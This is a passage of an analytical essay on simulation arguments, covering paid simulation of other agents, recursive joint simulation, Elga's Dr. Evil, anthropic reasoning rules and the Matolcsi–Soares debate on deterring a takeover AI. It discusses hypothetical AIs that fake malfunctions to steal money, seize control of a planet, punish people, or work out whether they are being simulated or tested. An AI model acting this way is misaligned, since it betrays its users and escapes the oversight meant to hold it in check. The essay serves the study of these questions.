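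An agent with an installed goal may still accept an offer not to act on it. In the entry game, the rival could offer the incumbent's manager 2.5 to accommodate it. The manager would accept, because 4 + 2.5 is more than the 6 he gets from fighting, and the rival would still gain 0.5 by entering. To prevent this, the owner needs a manager who values fighting at more than an extra 6, but less than the 9 at which he would start looking for fights. A careful designer would make the goal resist offers from the target, because accepting them would defeat its purpose, but would have less reason to make it resist unrelated offers. The origin of a goal is therefore some evidence of which offers the agent will refuse.

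If simulators can modify themselves, a reluctant one will remove its commitment device once the target has chosen. A converted one will generally keep its desire to punish, because it judges any change by what it wants now, and a version of itself without the desire wouldn't run the simulation. But if it still thinks that its original values should prevail, it may remove the desire as soon as it safely can, just as someone with a violent temper may wish to be rid of it. A target that foresees this has no reason to take the desire seriously, so an effective conversion must also change which desires the simulator wants to have.

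If a simulator learns that its targets will ignore the simulation before it has turned its commitment into a desire, it has no reason to acquire the desire, but if it learns this afterwards, it will usually carry on. The exception is a desire that refers to the targets' beliefs, such as a wish to punish only those who expected punishment and disobeyed anyway. If nobody expected punishment, the simulator does nothing, as an agent that cares about deterrence would, even though deterrence no longer matters to it.

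### What is left of the distinction

Once a commitment has become a goal, the agent's history adds little to predictions of its behavior if its present goals are known. But those goals are rarely known, and the history is evidence about them. A goal installed to influence a target is likely to keep features of a precommitment, such as singling out people who could have foreseen their treatment, whereas a desire to re-enact a dinner party need not. This evidence is weaker if the goal passes through many successors that each alter it slightly, or if it originally evolved for use on someone else.

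The goal's origin also determines when resistance can work. A target's refusal to give in can discourage someone from installing the goal, but it can't discourage an agent that already has the goal from acting on it. That agent may be a successor that never made a commitment, such as an AI like Roko's whose designers gave it a lasting wish to punish. In that case, persuading the designers that the policy was a mistake would change nothing unless they could still alter the successor.

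## Simulating others in order to learn about them

An agent that simulates others to learn about them needs neither a precommitment nor a terminal goal of running simulations. Naval architects tow a model hull through a tank to learn how a ship will handle, and they stop once they know. Someone who simulates a mind to predict its behaviour has the same kind of reason, and still has it when the simulation is due to start, so they have no incentive to back out. The simulation is worth running if the answer improves a later decision enough to justify the resources used.

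### Paying to simulate the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of her payoff to simulate the other. If she does, she learns exactly what the other player will do and makes her best reply. The other player doesn't find out whether she has run the simulation, or can't react to it. The model also rules out threats that would hurt the simulator to carry out, so precommitment on her side plays no part.

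In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, it will earn $50,000, which Alice and Bobble will split. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. If Alice can't check, Bobble will probably cheat, so she declines and neither gains anything.

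Bobble then releases enough of the AI's code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. The table lists the gains in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first and Bobble's second.

| Alice's choice | The AI is honest | The AI cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Trust it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Simulate it, then decide | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Let *d* be the probability that Bobble cheats. Trusting it blindly is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* to Alice, and simulating it first is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 7. These are equal when *d* is 7 per cent. If Bobble cheated less often than this, Alice wouldn't bother to simulate it, and Bobble would do better to cheat every time. If it cheated more often, she would never trust it blindly, and cheating would gain it nothing. Bobble gets 25 from honesty and 150 from cheating an Alice who doesn't check, so it is indifferent when she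 trusts it blindly one time in six. In equilibrium, Bobble therefore cheats 7 per cent of the time and Alice simulates it five times in six. She gains $16,250 on average, and Bobble gains $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away, remains possible.

The prospect of a simulation therefore makes Bobble behave better, which is the effect a committed simulator wants to have on its target. But Alice doesn't need to commit to anything. She simulates the AI to protect her own money, and a 7 per cent chance of avoiding a $100,000 loss is worth exactly the $7,000 she pays. So the claim that only a commitment or a terminal goal could explain a simulation fails when the simulator still has a decision to make about its target. The claim is more plausible for a simulator like Roko's AI, which can't use anything it learns to bring about its own creation sooner.

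If the programmer charged only $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1 per cent of the time, but Alice would still run the simulation five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cheating and not cheating. If the price were above $20,000, she would do better to walk away. Kovařík and colleagues show that in other games too, changing the price of simulation changes only the other player's strategy, not the simulator's, except at certain threshold prices.

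They also prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation generally allows an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. In other games, it can hurt the simulator. In one example, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 if simulation is impossible. If the simulator always simulates before it moves, the other player can choose a move to which the simulator's best reply gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2.

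Simulation can even hurt both parties. Suppose two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100, and one of them will keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. Her partner would go to prison for a wrong guess, and there are 456,976 possibilities, so he has no reason to try. If he can easily simulate her choosing the password, he will steal her share. She foresees this and refuses to go into business with him.

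These results assume that the simulation is perfect and that only one side can run it. Bobble might also hand over the code of a more honest AI than the one it intends to use, in which case Alice would learn about the wrong agent.

### When both sides watch the same simulation

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, two AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, and both watch a simulation of themselves playing it before they choose. A single simulation doesn't help them cooperate. AIs that have just watched one know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect. The simulated AIs can't change this by cooperating.

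The device works better if the simulated AIs also watch a simulation before acting, as do the AIs in that simulation, and so on. To prevent an endless chain, the device has a small chance, say 1 per cent, of not starting each new simulation. When that happens, the innermost pair acts without having watched anything, the pair above sees the result and acts, and so on up to the real pair, which acts last. Only the real pair's choices have any payoff, and every AI in the chain cares only about that payoff.

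An AI in this position has a 1 per cent chance of being real and a 99 per cent chance of being watched by another pair. Suppose everyone cooperates until they see somebody defect, and defects from then on. With the payoffs used earlier, an AI that has seen only cooperation expects $10 if it cooperates. If it defects, it gets $15 if it is real. If it is being watched, everyone above it defects as well, and its real counterpart gets $1. Defecting is therefore worth $1.14 on average. Cooperating is better whenever the chance of being watched is above 5/14, or about 36 per cent.

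Kovařík and colleagues prove that the procedure is strategically equivalent to a repeated game, with the innermost simulation as the first round. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can constant defection, or an arrangement in which one AI has to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations it has watched is a multiple of ten. If the number of simulations has a known limit, an AI that has watched the maximum knows that it is real. It therefore defects, and in the prisoner's dilemma this leads, by backward induction, to defection in every earlier round.

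In this procedure, the simulated AIs cooperate because their actions may inform the pair one level up, and nobody rewards or punishes them. Elga's villain, by contrast, had to fear torture inside the simulation, which wouldn't move an agent that cares only about the real world. The procedure works only if someone looks at the result before acting, so it doesn't help a simulator whose target has already chosen.

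The AIs must also be unable to tell whether they are in a simulation, and Kovařík and colleagues consider two objections to this. One is that such uncertainty is impossible in principle, perhaps because simulated consciousness isn't real consciousness and an agent can tell which it has. They have nothing new to say about humans, but they reply that an AI already runs on a computer and receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a simulation could supply the same bits. Even if some future conscious AI could always tell the difference, programmers routinely test simpler AIs that can't.

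The other objection is that, in practice, a capable agent might find an experiment that exposes the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues take this more seriously, but describe a case where it hardly applies. Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and each gives her a program that reads the results of earlier simulations and outputs a donation amount. The programs' only input is a list of numbers, so if Cecile's computer is secure, they cannot determine which run decides the real donation. If the programs had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing copies of the banks' systems.

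Fooling an agent therefore gets harder the more of the world it has to deal with, and probably the more it tries to find out where it is. An AI taking over a planet would be about the hardest agent to fool, for both reasons.

### A survey of possible rivals

*Our Reality* (Miller and Turchin, 2025) suggests that our world is a simulation run to gather information. In this account, the simulator is a paperclip maximiser, a common label for an AI with a goal that its makers would have found worthless. It is expanding through space and expects to meet other AIs. It wants to know what they will be like so that it can decide how many resources to put into weapons, avoid destructive wars, and perhaps trade with AIs it hasn't met yet.

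The argument has four main premises:

- Humans are likely to create an AI of this kind.
- Humans are a fairly typical technological species, so such AIs often come into existence.
- Whatever its goal, such an AI would devote significant resources to working out which superintelligences it will meet.
- We are most likely to be in the kind of simulation that contains the most observers like us.

The AI would simulate the species that build its rivals, rather than the rivals themselves, because there are far fewer kinds of evolved mind than kinds of possible AI. Simulating a rival could also be dangerous, and the rival's real counterparts might regard it as hostile.

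Miller and Turchin list many facts that their hypothesis would explain, such as that we seem to live just before the arrival of superintelligence and that no aliens have contacted us. They also cite the suffering and dull lives that Turchin and colleagues discussed in 2019. The list is weaker evidence than it looks. As one commenter pointed out, a benevolent AI would also want to know about its rivals, so we can infer little about the simulator's values from the timing. Miller and Turchin also treat both the complexity of the world and the simplicity of its physical laws as evidence, although they concede that the second point counts against the first.

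The third premise is also open to doubt. Miller and Turchin acknowledge that intelligent life may be so rare, and the universe may expand so quickly, that the AI expects never to meet a rival. Superintelligences might also be able to predict one another from game theory alone.

The most damaging objection is to the last premise. A commenter noted that engineers who simulate cars and aeroplanes don't model every molecule, because much simpler models are accurate enough. An AI that wanted to know what humans would build could similarly run a vast number of simplified simulations, perhaps with no conscious beings in them. It might then learn everything it wanted without creating any observers like us.

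Several people replied that a simulation can use little computing power and still contain conscious people. It might fill in the details of a tree only when somebody looks closely, or model only the most influential people in full. One person who replied argued that simulated brains need detail because without it they wouldn't make decisions as evolved creatures do. Only this argument addresses the objection that conscious observers might be unnecessary. The other replies show just that simulating them might not take too much computing power.

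Suppose an AI wants to know what share of civilisations lose control of their AIs, the true figure is one half, and the same resources could run either 1,000 detailed simulations or a million crude ones. The typical random error would be about 1.6 percentage points with the detailed simulations and only 0.05 with the crude ones. But if the crude model is biased by 5 points, running it more often won't reduce the bias, and the AI can discover the bias only by comparing the model with something better. A careful AI would probably run some detailed simulations to check the crude ones, though far fewer than if it had no crude ones.

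An advanced agent might also concentrate its simulations on cases that are hard to predict. A commenter compared this to testing a poker program, where there is little point in replaying hands the program always folds. Someone in such a simulation would be unusually likely to live at a time when important events depended on chance. If so, a civilisation whose future was easy to predict would appear in fewer simulations.

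### Reasoning instead of simulating

A simulator could also use what it learns for acausal trade. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that almost any simulation of our period would show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Someone running a simulation for entertainment could sell these results to neighbours interested in such trades. Commenters replied that people produce useful information far more often than they sell it, and that a simulator who kept only the most entertaining outcomes would have a misleading sample.

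There may also be too many civilisations to simulate them all. If traders simulate only a sample, the free-rider problem returns, because nobody checks on the civilisations outside it. One possible solution is for every civilisation to simulate a million others, so that each appears in a million simulations on average. Civilisations could then reward only those they see rewarding others. The rewards would go to what the real civilisations value, not to the simulated people.

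In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) doubts that trade needs simulations. In the usual story, as Critch describes it, humans simulate an alien civilisation, which is simulating the humans, who are simulating the aliens, and so on. Critch argues that it would be much more efficient for each side to write out an argument or a formal proof about the other, because this needn't lead to an infinite regress.

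One of Critch's examples is Payor's lemma, a theorem about provability. Let *x* be the statement that both sides cooperate, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. According to the lemma, if one can prove

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*,

then one can prove *x*. To see how this might help, suppose each side knows that the other will cooperate if it can prove that □*x* implies *x*, that is, that a proof of their cooperation would guarantee it. Any proof of *x* can easily be turned into a proof that □*x* implies *x*, which is what both policies ask for. So if *x* were provable, both sides would cooperate. This reasoning is itself a proof that □*x* implies *x*. Both policies therefore take effect and both sides cooperate, although neither has simulated the other.

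Critch also thinks that civilisations would do better to work out which norms most others would accept than to bargain with them one at a time. The leading candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries, such as not entering someone's home without their consent.

A reviewer on LessWrong agreed that acausal trade would mostly rely on abstract reasoning, but was unconvinced by the formal version, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the method far beyond simple games. Another reader thought some simulations would still be worthwhile, because every method has diminishing returns and a civilisation would therefore probably use several. It could avoid the regress by replacing the inner simulation with a plausible result. The possibility of being in a simulation might also influence targets that reason only causally.

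Critch's argument is strongest for two mature civilisations with settled policies, because a proof about what a civilisation will do requires a policy to reason about. It is weaker for a species like ours, which hasn't decided what it will do with advanced AI. Predicting that decision may take something much closer to a simulation, so people at our stage may be among the hardest for a trader to understand by reasoning alone.

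### What to expect in a simulation run for information

A simulator that wants information needs people to behave as they would in the world it is studying. Greene points out that altering a research simulation could make it irrelevant to the simulators' question. For example, if they changed human psychology so that nobody wanted to build simulations, they would no longer be studying human history. Rewards and punishments during the simulation would cause the same problem if anyone in it noticed them.

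Simulators might withhold useful knowledge from those they simulate. In the discussion of *Our Reality*, a commenter suggested that a civilisation might simulate others to see how they approach philosophy. When asked why the civilisation wouldn't share what it already knew, the commenter replied that it might fear its own approach was wrong but too attractive to resist once discovered.

An observer in such a simulation should therefore expect no reward or punishment, but expect the simulation to end when the simulator has its answer. Miller and Turchin predict that ours will end or restart when humans either lose control to a superintelligence or ensure they will never build one. It might end sooner if people guaranteed that they would build only a certain kind of superintelligence.

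Greene gives another reason why a simulation might end. If people inside it began to run detailed simulations of their own, the original computer would have to do the computing for those too, and programmers usually stop a program that exhausts its resources. In one of Greene's examples, a computer scientist called Margaret simulates millions of variations on her own past, and terminates any in which the simulated Margaret decides to do the same. She does this only to save computing power. Like Hanson's bored party guest, she treats simulated people according to what they do, without trying to influence anyone elsewhere.

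It is less clear that simulators would end a simulation because its inhabitants discovered they were in one. Greene considers this a serious risk. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that the worry is misplaced, and notes that the simulators could react only if they were monitoring us. A commenter on *Our Reality* adds that influential people in a real civilisation might also come to believe, reasonably but wrongly, that they were in a simulation, so simulators who want to predict that civilisation's AI need to know how the belief would affect it. On this view, the inhabitants' suspicion wouldn't harm the experiment, but proof that they were simulated might, because people in the real world wouldn't have such proof.

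Miller and Turchin followed their essay with an open letter to the simulator, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* (2025). They appeal to its self-interest rather than its conscience. They argue that humans could remain useful by finding its blind spots, looking for weaknesses in its plans and giving it practice in negotiation, especially if it made them smarter. They also invite it to send a discreet signal, such as a large improvement in their wealth or health.

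A commenter replied that any such favour would have to be historically insignificant, or it would spoil whatever the simulator was trying to learn. This is a good objection to favours during the experiment, but a weaker one to favours afterwards, when the simulator no longer needs people to behave naturally. By then, however, the simulated people would have to offer it something worth more than the resources needed to keep them running, and probably more than it could get from a fresh simulation.

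The observer's choices can still affect someone else. If the simulated AI in the trust game cheats, Alice takes her money away from the real one. Similarly, an expanding AI might be more willing to trade with real species like ours if it learned from its simulations that such species keep their bargains. A simulated person who cares about those real people has a reason to behave as they would want, even though the simulator won't reward the simulated person for it.

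## How confident an observer should be of being simulated

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a villain on the moon, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which Dr. Evil knows never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of his battlestation. The duplicate's experiences match his at every moment, so it is reading the same message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture it. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender.

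Dr. Evil might object that he remembers growing up as Dr. Evil. Elga replies that he can trust these memories about what happened to Dr. Evil, but not about whether it happened to him. Similarly, someone who knew that a surgeon had given them another person's childhood memories could be sure that some child once held a one-eyed teddy bear while knowing that they had never held it themselves.

According to Elga's general indifference principle, similar centered worlds deserve equal credence. A possible world is a complete way for things to be, and a centered world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it, so it also settles who one is and what time it is. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them can't tell their situations apart.

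Without the restriction to a single possible world, you would have to be as confident of being a brain in a vat in some other possible world as of being an ordinary person. Elga calls this absurd and thinks it reasonable to give such sceptical stories very little credence. The principle applies only once someone believes the duplicates exist. In an example Elga borrows from the philosopher Hartry Field, a maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats and notices that the program supplying their experiences is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If there are a great many brains, he should be confident that he is one of them.

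### The coin and the coma

Elga defends the principle with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable situations. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, but the result makes no difference to the duplication. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences when he wakes:

- His credence in heads should be 10 per cent, as it was before he went to sleep.
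- It should stay at 10 per cent if he learns that he is Al, because the coin had nothing to do with who he is.
- It should also stay at 10 per cent if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

Let *a* be his credence that he is Al. By the first two claims, his credence that he is Al and the coin landed heads is 0.1*a*, and his credence that he is the duplicate and it landed tails is 0.9(1 − *a*). The third claim then requires

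0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1,

which is true only if *a* is one half.

The third claim is the controversial one. To support it, Elga changes the experiment so that only one of the two wakes up: Al if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate if it lands tails. The other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes up has exactly the information described in the third claim. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin, because Al knew in advance that someone would wake up feeling like this whether the coin landed heads or tails.

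Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this reasoning is circular. Al has lost information, because he no longer knows who he is, and he has learned that his identity is perfectly correlated with the coin. If *a* is 0.9, his credence in heads on waking from the coma experiment should be 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50 per cent. It stays at 10 per cent only if *a* is one half, and that value of *a* is what Elga set out to prove. Elga replied by email that the third claim could serve as an undefended premise if it were appealing in itself. Azhar and colleagues agreed that this would avoid the circularity, but they don't find the claim appealing.

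Elga's premise has some support. If researchers ran the coma experiment many times and everyone who woke up was 50 per cent confident of heads, the coin would have landed heads for only one in ten of them. That is a good reason to stay 10 per cent confident of heads. But this argument gives the duplicate's mistakes as much weight as Al's, and someone who cared only about whether Al was right could reject it.

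The objection is also compatible with most of Elga's conclusion. Azhar and colleagues still think it reasonable for Al to divide his credence evenly if he has no reason to favour either identity, and deny only that he has to.

### Risk and uncertainty

Brian Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), rejects the principle itself. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is a matter of uncertainty, because nobody has comparable grounds for a definite probability. Weatherson thinks that Al is uncertain in this sense about who he is, and that a range of probabilities represents his opinion better than a single number. Al could treat the two possibilities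 alike by giving each a range of 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1.

On this view, the coin in the coma experiment becomes uncertain too. Weatherson compares the experiment to a case in which a gambler, Mack, rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows nothing about horses, but hears that Mack has won. She now knows that he rolled a two if and only if horse two won, so her opinion about the die becomes as vague as her opinion about the horse.

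If Weatherson is right, simulators may find it much harder to influence anyone. Nelson's hostile AI behaves considerately if its credence in being a copy is above 0.001, and Matolcsi's does so if its credence is above one in eleven. An AI with a credence range of 0.2 to 0.8 is above both thresholds. But if its range is 0 to 1, it can't use either threshold to decide what to do, and the simulator may not be able to narrow the range by running more copies.

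Weatherson also argues that the principle leads to strange results when there are infinitely many duplicates. In one example, Dr. Evil has made infinitely many immortal copies of Morgan and wipes each one's memory every fifty years. Each copy has a serial number written on her left leg and her number of memory wipes written on her right, but she can't see either. Under the principle, if Morgan learned that her left number was 57, she would be certain that her right number was larger, because only finitely many numbers are 57 or less. If she learned her right number first, she would be certain that her left number was at least as large. Weatherson regards this as good evidence against the principle but not a refutation.

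One possible reply is that the rules of probability Morgan breaks are themselves at fault. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had already rejected one of them, countable additivity, because it rules out spreading probability evenly over all the whole numbers. The philosopher Darren Bradley has also defended Elga's principle against Weatherson, in a thesis chapter and a later paper.

### When the simulator may not exist

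Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists, but most observers don't know whether anyone is simulating them. They have to combine uncertainty about what the world contains with uncertainty about who they are in it, and Elga's indifference principle doesn't specify how. The two main rules for doing this both assume that principle.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, uses an example to contrast the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions. You wake up alone in a white room, where a message on the wall tells you that God tossed a fair coin and created one person in such a room if it landed heads, or a million if it landed tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of observers you count as relevantly like yourself. Everyone in that group is in a white room whichever way the coin landed, so your credence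 in heads stays at one half. Under the self-indication assumption, you also weight the probability of each possible world by the number of people in it who are in your situation, so your credence in heads is about one in a million.

Suppose that a simulator runs *N* copies of an observer with probability *r*, and otherwise runs none. With the self-sampling assumption, the observer's credence that the copies exist remains *r*. If they do, *N* of the *N* + 1 observers in this situation are copies, so the credence in being simulated is

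*rN*/(*N* + 1).

With the self-indication assumption, the world without copies has a weight of 1 − *r*, because it contains one such observer, and the world with copies has a weight of *r*(*N* + 1). These add up to *rN* + 1, of which *rN* belongs to the copies. The credence in being simulated is therefore

*rN*/(*rN* + 1).

| *r* | *N* | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 33% |
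| 0.01 | 10 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 99.99% |

With the self-sampling formula, the credence can never exceed *r*, however many copies there are. With the self-indication formula, a simulator can make up for a low *r* by running more copies, or by seeming likely to run them. An observer who accepts the self-indication formula can therefore dismiss a story about a simulator that runs a billion copies, for example, only by giving it a probability well below one in a billion.

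Both formulas assume that the original observer exists whether or not the simulator runs any copies, and that the copies can't tell themselves apart from the original. They also assume that the observer can estimate *r* from evidence that would be just as reliable inside a simulation. The Philosophy Defense Force gives Dr. Evil such evidence, but an ordinary person's evidence about future computers comes from a world that might be simulated.

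The self-sampling formula also assumes that the reference class contains only people in the observer's situation. Suppose that it also contains 1,000 other people who exist whether or not the simulation is run. Without a simulation, 1 member in 1,001 is in the observer's situation, but with 1,000 copies of the observer, 1,001 in 2,001 are. Being in that situation is then strong evidence for the simulation, and the observer's credence in being simulated rises from 1 per cent to about 83 per cent. If the simulator also makes 1,000 copies of each of the other people, the proportion is the same with or without the simulation, and the credence falls back to 1 per cent. So with a broad reference class, a simulator that copies only its target makes the target more confident of being simulated than one that recreates a whole society.

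Carlsmith objects that nobody has explained what determines the right reference class. The self-sampling assumption can also have bizarre consequences. Suppose an observer sees a boulder rolling towards a puppy and firmly intends to create a vast number of people if the boulder doesn't swerve. If it hits the puppy, the observer would be one of the first members of a huge population, which is an unlikely position for a random member. The assumption therefore implies that the observer should expect the boulder to swerve. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that planned to simulate a great many other people could conclude that something would probably stop it.

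The standard objection to the self-indication assumption is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, in which two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies vastly more observers. A philosopher who accepts the assumption would be almost certain of that theory without waiting for an experiment. Carlsmith still prefers the self-indication assumption, partly because the self-sampling assumption leads to similar overconfidence in other cases. Both assumptions have problems with infinite populations.

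### Chances and proportions

In Nelson's coin-toss example, the original and the copies never exist in the same possible world. This violates an assumption behind the formulas, and Elga's principle doesn't apply. Under the self-sampling assumption, the hostile AI's credence in being a copy is one half whether Alice's AI runs one copy or a million. Under the self-indication assumption, it is *N*/(*N* + 1), which rises with the number of copies, *N*.

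The same issue affects Matolcsi's plan to compensate for a low chance of success by running more simulations. In an exchange quoted in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares points out that a 20 per cent chance that humanity succeeds doesn't mean it succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches into which quantum events split the world. The outcome may already be settled the same way in nearly all of them, even though no one knows which way.

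Suppose that each civilisation that succeeds runs 1,000 simulations. If 20 per cent of civilisations succeed, there are 250 simulated hostile AIs for every real one. Any of these AIs that can't tell which it is should be 99.6 per cent confident of being simulated, whichever rule it uses. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that practically all civilisations succeed and an 80 per cent chance that practically none do, its confidence should be about 20 per cent under the self-sampling assumption and still at least 99.6 per cent under the self-indication assumption. More simulations therefore reliably raise an AI's confidence only if successful and failed civilisations exist in the same world.

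Even then, success may be too rare. Soares gives an example in which humanity is 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, a chance of about 1 in 4 × 10²². To raise the AI's credence above one in eleven, the successful civilisations would each have to run about 4 × 10²¹ simulations, offering ten planets in each. Matolcsi replies that the relevant proportion is the success rate among all civilisations roughly like ours, including those whose histories separated from ours 200 years ago. He thinks this is much larger than the share of branches that succeed from today's position.

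### How the simulator's motive affects the numbers

If the simulator acts on a precommitment, *r* is the probability that someone made the commitment, that they follow through, and that the observer is worth influencing. For example, if the first has a probability of 0.1, the second 0.5 given the first, and the third 0.2 given both, then *r* is 0.01. An observer can put the third probability close to zero if their choices don't matter to any simulator, if they could never have foreseen a simulator, or if the commitment is a threat and they predictably ignore threats. Someone who lives near a likely target can't put it quite so low, because the simulator may need to include the target's neighbours.

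A committed simulator chooses *N* to suit its target. In an earlier example, a real target would lose 50 by complying and a simulated one would gain 1, so a target certain that the simulator existed would comply if there were 51 copies. If *r* is 0.01 and the target uses the self-indication assumption, the simulator needs more than 5,000 copies. If the target uses the self-sampling assumption with a narrow reference class, no number of copies is enough, and the simulator has to raise the reward above 4,950. Either change uses more resources, which makes the simulator less likely to follow through and so reduces *r*.

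Matolcsi also suggests ways to stop an AI from concluding that *r* is low. Some simulations could contain humans who are worse at cooperating than real ones, so that a real AI whose makers cooperated badly would suspect that other humans had done better. The simulated universe could be smaller than the real one, so that the AI would expect its simulators to have far more resources than it could see. The simulators could also tamper with a simulated AI's calculations so that it underestimated humanity's chances. A real AI that arrived at a low estimate would then have a reason to distrust that estimate. Matolcsi isn't sure that this last method would be ethical.

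Rival simulators can undo this by running copies of their own. Elga noticed that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each having experiences like his and facing torture if it surrendered. When he read the message, he should then have been confident that he was one of those brains. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga found it uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race". Bushnaq's hostile AI competes in the same way when it simulates its younger self to make the younger self ignore humans.

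If the simulator has a terminal goal, follow-through and the observer's importance no longer matter, and *r* is the probability that a simulator with that goal exists and has the means to pursue it. Nearly everything else depends on *N*, which is the number of minds the simulator can create multiplied by the share of them in the observer's situation. A simulator that wanted to relive one dinner party a billion times would make a billion copies of each guest and none of anyone else. One that wanted to create every possible happy mind might make far more minds in total but very few copies of any particular person.

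A simulator may also reproduce someone's surroundings without creating anyone in that person's position. Matolcsi would rather not create conscious humans in his simulations, so he takes his own consciousness as some evidence that he isn't in one of the simulations he proposes. But an AI observing him can't be sure that he is conscious.

### Soares's objection about possible minds

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares argues that simulators who have never observed a hostile AI can't tell which AI to simulate. If they can only narrow it down to 2^*h* equally likely possibilities and *h* is 50, there are more than 10¹⁵ possibilities, and a million simulations would cover about one in a billion of them. Soares concludes that a real AI should think it very unlikely that it is in a simulation unless the simulators run exponentially many,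 and they don't have enough planets to reward that many AIs.

Soares compares the simulators to someone trying to describe a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. That person can easily invent an arrangement of particles that looks right. But if time ran backwards, the real arrangement would gather in the corner, and hardly any of the invented ones would. Similarly, the simulators can invent plausible planets and AIs, but the laws of physics produce hardly any of them from the Big Bang.

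Matolcsi replies that the AI doesn't know which worlds physics produces either. Suppose it knows only that half of all civilisations control their AIs and that each of those civilisations runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that has taken over should have a credence of two thirds that it is simulated. If it then learns the strength of gravity on its planet and the name of its creator, its credence should stay the same, because these details are equally surprising whether the world is real or simulated.

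He also imagines that God tells two very different AIs that they are the only ones in existence, and that one is real and the other simulated. Neither can tell which it is, so he expects both to give up a planet for the chance of ten. Soares objects that this result depends entirely on God's assurance, which rules out the many other AIs that the simulators might have created.

Another commenter restated Soares's objection in terms of the universal prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. A program for a simulated AI has to describe the universe and then locate the simulation inside it, so it is longer than a program for a real AI. Matolcsi answered that locating a server on a distant planet takes no more information than locating the Earth, and that the simulators could even let life evolve on physical planets if necessary. Soares accepted this for simulators with only one possible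 simulation to run, but argued that if they have 2^*h* to choose from, specifying their choice takes another *h* bits. The two disagreed so much that Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet, to be decided by judges, and Soares was willing to take it.

Elga's principle can't settle how confident an AI should be that it is simulated, because the simulated AIs aren't exact copies of the real one. But the differences help an AI only if it knows which details are real. Soares concedes that the AI couldn't calculate what physics produces, but he thinks it should assume the calculation would confirm that its world is real, because that is by far the simplest explanation of what it sees. He admits that this step is inelegant and that nobody has a proper theory of how minds much smaller than the universe ought to reason.

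Matolcsi's argument is stronger than Soares's for a young AI with limited knowledge. If two thirds of such AIs were in simulations and all of them reasoned as Soares recommends, the two thirds in simulations would wrongly conclude that they were real. Soares's objection becomes stronger as the AI learns to work out which worlds physics produces. It is also stronger against a simulator that has to reproduce a mind it has never observed than against one like Roko's AI, which would have records of its targets and so would have to guess much less.

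## Whether an observer's choice affects its treatment

An observer who is 90 per cent confident of being in a simulation may still have no reason to change its behaviour, because the simulator may treat it the same way whatever it does. Similarly, a student who is certain that her teacher will mark an exam has no reason to revise for it if the teacher gives everyone the same mark. The observer therefore has to ask whether its choice affects what a simulator does, as well as whether a simulator will do anything to it.

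A simulator's motive doesn't determine whether an observer's choice affects how the observer is treated. A simulator with a terminal goal might treat everyone alike because it wants to relive the past, or reward the virtuous because it enjoys playing God. A committed simulator nearly always makes its treatment depend on someone's choice, since a target has no reason to change its behaviour for treatment it would get anyway. But the observer may not be the one choosing. Suppose a simulator wants to influence a president, and reproduces the whole cabinet to make the simulation convincing. If it punishes everyone in the simulation when the president refuses, a simulated minister will suffer for the president's choice.

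### One demand, several simulators

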